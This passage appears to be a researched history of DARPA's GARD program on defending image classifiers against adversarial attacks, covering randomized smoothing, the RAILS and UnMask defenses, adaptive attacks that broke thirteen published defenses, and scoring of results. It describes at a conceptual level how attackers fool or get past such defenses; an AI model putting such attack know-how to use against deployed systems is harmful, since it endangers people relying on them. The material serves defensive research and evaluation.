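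A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of an attacker who has to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. This calculation assumes that the cipher has no flaw offering a shortcut, which cryptographers generally cannot prove. They rely on the assumption because so many people have looked for such flaws and failed to find them, and Draper admired this openness to scrutiny. With that assumption, an engineer can choose a level of security before building anything, whereas a machine learning engineer has to build the model and attack it, and the result covers only the attacks tried.

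Draper slightly overstated the gap, since theory did offer guarantees against some narrow kinds of change. *Auto-ART* credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing one such method, randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and gives the label that most copies receive. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label, with p above one half. Then no alteration smaller than

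R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. In practice the system has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a small chance of error.

If σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p is 90%, the limit R is about 0.64. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels of a color picture and shifts each of the 7,500 values by 0.5 makes a change of size 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is more than sixty times the limit. The guarantee holds for any attack within the limit, but it does not cover the stickers that Draper kept bringing up, so his complaint was fair for physical attacks.

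Theory was also a larger part of Draper's work than his interviews suggest. He told the podcast hosts that he spoke less about GARD's theoretical research because it was of little use to anyone but specialists. He created a program, the Geometries of Learning, that funded mathematical models of deep neural networks to predict how they behave in new conditions. His public emphasis on tools partly reflects his audience of radio listeners and open-source developers, who had much more use for tools than for theory.

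### Cars, regulators and insurers

Although DARPA's mission is national security, GARD shared its results with everyone. Draper defended this by describing a city where a large share of the cars drive themselves. An adversary who could make them crash would paralyze the city without touching a military target. He applied the same reasoning to other countries, because companies buy software across borders, and safe American software is of little use if the Canadian software connected to it "has holes". Part of IBM's ART team was in Ireland. Draper also thought open source suited a free society, which does well when individuals have power.

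The example of the city was a worry about the future. Wang, Xie and colleagues later found that most published methods for hiding traffic signs failed on the commercial cars they tested, and stopping a whole city would take an attack that works on many cars in many places. Draper wanted defenses for AI to be in use before large attacks began. Engineers had connected the world's computers before they thought seriously about malicious users, he argued, and had been catching up ever since. Silicon Valley had not done more already, he suggested, because a bad film recommendation harms nobody and companies had little reason to pay for protection until AI controlled things like brakes.

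Draper declined to judge particular draft laws on AI and argued for measurement instead. A more robust system usually loses some accuracy, and a regulator needs answers to the questions he asked: "How much are we giving up? How much robustness are we getting?" GARD's two official scores could not have shown how much accuracy was lost. Armory was meant to let testers estimate the risk of using a given system in a given way. Draper thought insurers would want to know that risk too, since they might have to pay when a vulnerable car crashed. He favored strict standards for safety-critical systems and looser ones elsewhere, and feared rules so heavy that nobody could use AI. He said he did not know where the right balance lay.

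Lawmakers began setting requirements before reliable measurements were available. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act sets strict robustness requirements for high-risk systems, while inconsistencies between tests can "severely distort" the results and create false confidence. It presents AttackBench, a standard procedure for finding which implementations of an attack best expose a model's weaknesses. If a model passes because the tester used a poor implementation, the regulator learns nothing about its safety. Draper was right that sensible rules need good measurements, but testers with a shared toolbox still had to work out how to make them.

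### A community to outlive the funding

The contest between attackers and defenders would continue after GARD's funding ended in 2024, as would the need for testing. Draper said DARPA's practice is to enter an area, create something that can sustain itself, and leave. He hoped for an international open-source community, with IBM continuing to work on ART and Two Six Technologies on Armory. He looked to universities, which had supplied most of ART's algorithms, for new ones, and to companies and governments for testing, because that work "tends not to happen in academia".

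Draper wanted the community to concentrate on two tools, ART and Armory, citing an old joke that one standard is useful and twenty are not. ART had the stronger start because it existed before GARD, and a Linux Foundation body for open-source AI had recently made it a "graduated" project in recognition of its activity and growing use. Armory came out of GARD and was intended for testing departments, which may run a tool for years without contributing code.

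Draper left DARPA before the handover was complete. He had expected to leave about half a year after the podcast because DARPA limits managers' terms, and in 2023 he returned to Colorado State University to chair its computer science department.

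## What became of the founding aims, 2020 to 2026

While Draper was presenting GARD's testing tools to the public, the program's research teams were working on the defenses that Siegelmann had asked for. One team, made up of engineers, biologists and mathematicians at the University of Michigan, took the immune system comparison literally and built the Robust Adversarial Immune-inspired Learning System (RAILS), which treats an altered picture much as a body treats a germ. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) name GARD as the funder of the work in *Immuno-mimetic Deep Neural Networks (Immuno-Net)*.

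### An immune system for pictures

When a mammal meets a new germ, it recruits a varied population of B cells, immune cells whose receptors fit the germ to differing degrees. The cells that fit best divide and mutate, and after several generations the population fits much better. Some of the cells then fight the current infection, and others remain as memory cells.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RAILS*, reduced this process to four steps. The first, sensing, quickly checks for suspicious inputs so that ordinary pictures can skip the rest. The team left this step out of its main experiments.

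The second step, flocking, searches the training pictures for those most like the input. The measure of likeness is called affinity:

A(x₁, x₂) = −‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖

Here f turns a picture into the list of numbers that one layer of a neural network computes for it, and the bars mean the distance between two such lists. Identical pictures have an affinity of 0, and less similar pictures have a more negative affinity. RAILS takes the same number of neighbors from every class, so if an attack has pushed a picture of a bird toward "cat", cat pictures don't start as a majority of the neighbors.

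In the third step, affinity maturation, RAILS breeds new examples from these neighbors, separately within each class. It copies them with random changes, then picks parents for the next generation with probability

P(xᵢ) = exp(A(xᵢ, x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(A(xⱼ, x)/τ)

where x is the input and τ controls how strongly the choice favors close matches. Each child takes every one of its values from one parent or the other, sometimes with a little noise added, and keeps its parents' label. For small color photographs the team ran ten generations. It was betting that descendants of the true class would end up closest to the input, because the attack had moved the picture only slightly.

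In the last step, consensus, RAILS labels the input by a vote among the 5% of examples closest to it. RAILS also saves the top 25% as memory, which it can add to its training data.

The team tested RAILS against the many-step attack that Mądry and colleagues had used for adversarial training. They compared the results with those of a plain neural network and an earlier defense that labels a picture by its nearest neighbors among the training pictures. For the color photographs, the network had already been adversarially trained.

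| Pictures | Method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Network alone | 99.16% | 1.01% |
| | Nearest neighbors | 97.99% | 71.05% |
| | RAILS | 97.95% | 76.67% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Network alone | 94.55% | 1.66% |
| | Nearest neighbors | 93.18% | 35.7% |
| | RAILS | 90.62% | 48.26% |
| Color photographs (CIFAR-10) | Network alone, adversarially trained | 87.26% | 32.57% |
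| | Nearest neighbors | 86.63% | 41.69% |
| | RAILS | 82% | 52.01% |

RAILS did best under attack on all three sets. On the photographs it beat the nearest-neighbor defense by 10.32 points, up from the 4.74 that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) had reported in the first version of the paper. Its developers reported no "appreciable loss" of accuracy on unaltered pictures, but on the photographs RAILS was more than five points less accurate than the network alone. Michigan Engineering's news article *Immune to hacks* (2022) reported that RAILS had improved overall accuracy.

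The comparison with adversarial training was also easy for RAILS to win. The team trained the comparison network on changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, then attacked it with changes of up to 8. Mądry and colleagues had trained for the full 8, and their model kept about 46% accuracy. The networks and the exact attacks differed, but RAILS's lead over well-matched adversarial training was probably closer to six percentage points than to nineteen.

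### How much of this was immunity

RAILS combines several defenses, and the most biological one, a breeding step called affinity maturation, did not contribute the most. When the team switched it off in a separate test on the photographs, accuracy under attack fell from 59.2% to 55.65%. The remaining accuracy came from the balanced search for neighbors and the underlying adversarially trained network.

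Siegelmann had admired the immune system most for its ability to remember attackers, but the evidence on memory is even more limited. The team generated 3,000 memory examples from handwritten digits, added them to the training data of the nearest-neighbor defense, and attacked 1,000 other digits. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.6%, or 23 more digits classified correctly. The team tested only one round of learning, on the easiest of the data sets, and left lifelong learning for future work.

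A good deal of the work on RAILS went into showing that it behaves like a real immune system. The biologists immunized mice, grew their B cells in culture and estimated how well the cells fitted a foreign protein over time. Affinity rose, dipped and rose again, both in the culture and in the computer. Alfred Hero, who co-led the project, told Michigan Engineering that the two learning curves "were exactly the same". The RAILS paper describes the patterns only as similar, and its biological curves are smooth lines drawn through five measurements over ten days. Even a perfect match would be little evidence of security, as DARPA had warned applicants in 2019.

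### Checking whether a scene makes sense

Intel announced that it would lead another GARD team, in a four-year project with the Georgia Institute of Technology that would begin by improving object detection through "spatial, temporal and semantic coherence". The team started from the observation that objects in real scenes have their parts in the right places, remain the same objects from one video frame to the next, and fit their surroundings. An attacker who wanted to change one label without being noticed would have to fake all of these properties too.

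Georgia Tech researchers had tried out the semantic part in *UnMask* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020). The paper acknowledges DARPA but doesn't mention GARD. It almost certainly belongs to the same project, though, because it lists the same agreement number as a later paper by the Intel and Georgia Tech team.

UnMask uses a second neural network that looks only for parts of objects, such as wheels, beaks and legs. Suppose an attack makes the main classifier label a bicycle as a bird. UnMask looks up the parts a bird should have, compares them with the parts it has found, and computes

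J = (number of parts in both lists) / (number of parts in either list)

A bird should have a beak, a wing and a tail, but the second network finds a wheel, a frame and pedals. The two lists have no parts in common, so J is 0 and UnMask flags the picture as tampered with. DARPA would not have accepted detection alone, but UnMask also chooses a new class for the picture, the one whose parts match best.

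In the best case, UnMask correctly labeled 93% of attacked pictures, and it was about 31 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training on average across all the attacks. On unaltered pictures it scored between 91% and 94%, compared with 97% or 98% for the unprotected classifier. However, each test involved only three or five classes, and the method works less well when classes share many parts, as cats and dogs do. More seriously, Freitas and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier but nothing about UnMask. UnMask's part finder is also a neural network, so an attacker who knew about it could try to fool both it and the classifier.

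By 2023 members of the team were also working on adversarial training, a more familiar defense. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for network designs that make it more effective. They recommended deeper and narrower networks, a first stage that shrinks the picture less abruptly, and smoother functions for turning each unit's input into its output. On ImageNet, a large picture collection of the scale DARPA had insisted on, the redesign raised one standard network's accuracy under attack from 34.96% to 44.14% and also improved its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

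On CIFAR-10 their best model reached 71.07% accuracy under attack and 93.27% without, the top result on a public leaderboard at the time. The new design contributed little to this, since the older network, trained the same way with 50 million generated images, had already reached 70.69% under attack. Both results under attack assume a cap on how much each pixel can change, the restriction DARPA had criticized in 2019. A GARD team had considerably improved the defense that the program set out to surpass, but within the same limit.

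### Thirteen more broken defenses

When GARD was only a few months old, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) published new evidence on how far such figures could be trusted. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they examined thirteen defenses that leading machine learning conferences had recently accepted. Their attacks got past all thirteen, and most of the defenses added no robustness over a baseline model. The creators of all but one defense acknowledged that the attacks worked.

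Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had reached a similar result two years earlier, but researchers had since become more careful. In 2017 hardly anyone tested a new defense with attacks designed for it. By 2020 nearly everyone did, including the creators of almost all of these thirteen defenses, but their tests were still too weak.

The study was partly reassuring for GARD, which barred its performers from inventing attacks. Tramèr and colleagues built every successful attack from tools already in the literature, so a program restricted to published attacks could, in principle, have exposed the same weaknesses. But no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because someone has to do the work of studying each defense and tuning the attack to it.

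The solicitation did not clearly provide for that work. DARPA told the testbed team to fit published attacks to the evaluation scenarios, but did not mention fitting them to each defense. These thirteen defenses could have passed a test that ran the same attack on many defenses. Within GARD, the Self-Study repository came closest to addressing the problem.

RAILS, published a year after the study, shows how hard it is to judge a defense from its makers' own tests. The Michigan team tried eight types of attack, and RAILS outperformed both of its rivals against each one. But its accuracy was slightly higher against AutoAttack, a demanding set of four attacks (52.84%), than against the simpler many-step attack (52.01%). Against the network alone, AutoAttack did more damage, as one would expect. The standard attacks probably targeted that network and largely ignored the breeding process around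 it. One attack that the team customized for the flocking step reduced accuracy to 45.5%. An attacker who targeted all of RAILS might well lower it further, so its scores are best read as upper limits.

### The results on DARPA's own scale

The RAILS, UnMask and *Robust Principles* papers report plain accuracies instead of the two scores DARPA had based its targets on. Their figures are detailed enough to convert roughly into those scores, but the conversion doesn't measure how the teams performed in GARD's official evaluations, which were to use other scenarios.

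On the house numbers, the undefended network's accuracy fell from 94.55% to 1.66%, and RAILS brought it back to 48.26%. That is half of the lost accuracy, a DFOM of 0.50. With the nearest-neighbor defense as the baseline, the DIBD was 1.37. Both scores pass the Phase 1 targets of 0.3 and 1.3 but miss the Phase 2 targets of 0.7 and 2. On the handwritten digits, the DFOM of 0.77 passed the Phase 2 target, but the DIBD of 1.08 missed even the Phase 1 target because the baseline was already good.

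ImageNet is a fairer test because the baseline there is adversarial training, as DARPA had suggested. Undefended networks usually get almost nothing right under attack. Assuming that holds here, Peng and colleagues' improvement from 34.96% to 44.14% gives a DIBD of about 1.26, just short of the Phase 1 target. The Phase 2 target of 2 would require about 70% accuracy under attack, almost exactly what their network scored on unaltered pictures. The final target of 3 would be impossible to reach, since it would require 105% accuracy.

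On these figures, GARD's published defenses were real improvements of the size DARPA had expected in the first year. GARD could not meet the later targets, partly because nobody had found a defense that good and partly because the targets were arithmetically impossible.

### The five-year forecast

Siegelmann's other founding idea was that machines should keep learning while in use. In the 2020 interview with Federal News Network, she predicted that within five years most AI would be L2M or include L2M components.

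By 2025 the AI systems most people used were large language models, whose internal settings developers still fixed before release. A chatbot could use what a person told it during a conversation, and some products kept notes for later conversations, but the underlying model stayed the same until its developer retrained it. Siegelmann had called such systems "frozen" in 2017. The first half of the forecast was therefore wrong, and the second half is too vague to judge, since a generous reader could count the stored notes as a component of lifelong learning.

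Frozen models suited the approach Draper had come to favor, because users get the same model that the evaluator tested. If the model kept learning after the test, the result would apply only to the version the evaluator saw.

### The handover to the Pentagon

DARPA began to pass on GARD's results as the program's funding was ending. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the Information Innovation Office, said that some of the program's tools and capabilities had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO dates from 2022 and promotes the use of AI across the department. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing in fiscal 2025.

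Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. The claim was fair for noise patterns, given the previous year's leaderboard result, but it is a modest claim in this field because the model behind that result still got 29% of small photographs wrong under a limited attack.

The GARD results that Turek described as useful to others were mostly tools. DARPA had released them as open source to "raise defenses broadly", and the CDAO could adapt them to military needs. The CDAO would still have substantial work to do, because GARD's researchers had not shown that their methods would protect a program that has to tell a tank from a school bus, the example Turek gave.

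The budget documents of the time still attributed the weakness of existing defenses to "a focus on individual attack methods", as Siegelmann had in 2019, but gave equal weight to a second cause, "weak methods for testing and evaluation". The stated goal, which DefenseScoop quoted as systems "suitable for use in adversarial environments", had also become more modest than Siegelmann's.

DARPA returned to the subject in 2025 with SABER, a program for testing the security of battlefield AI. SABER covered the military systems that GARD had left out. Its purpose was testing, which GARD had included in 2019 to support the search for defenses.
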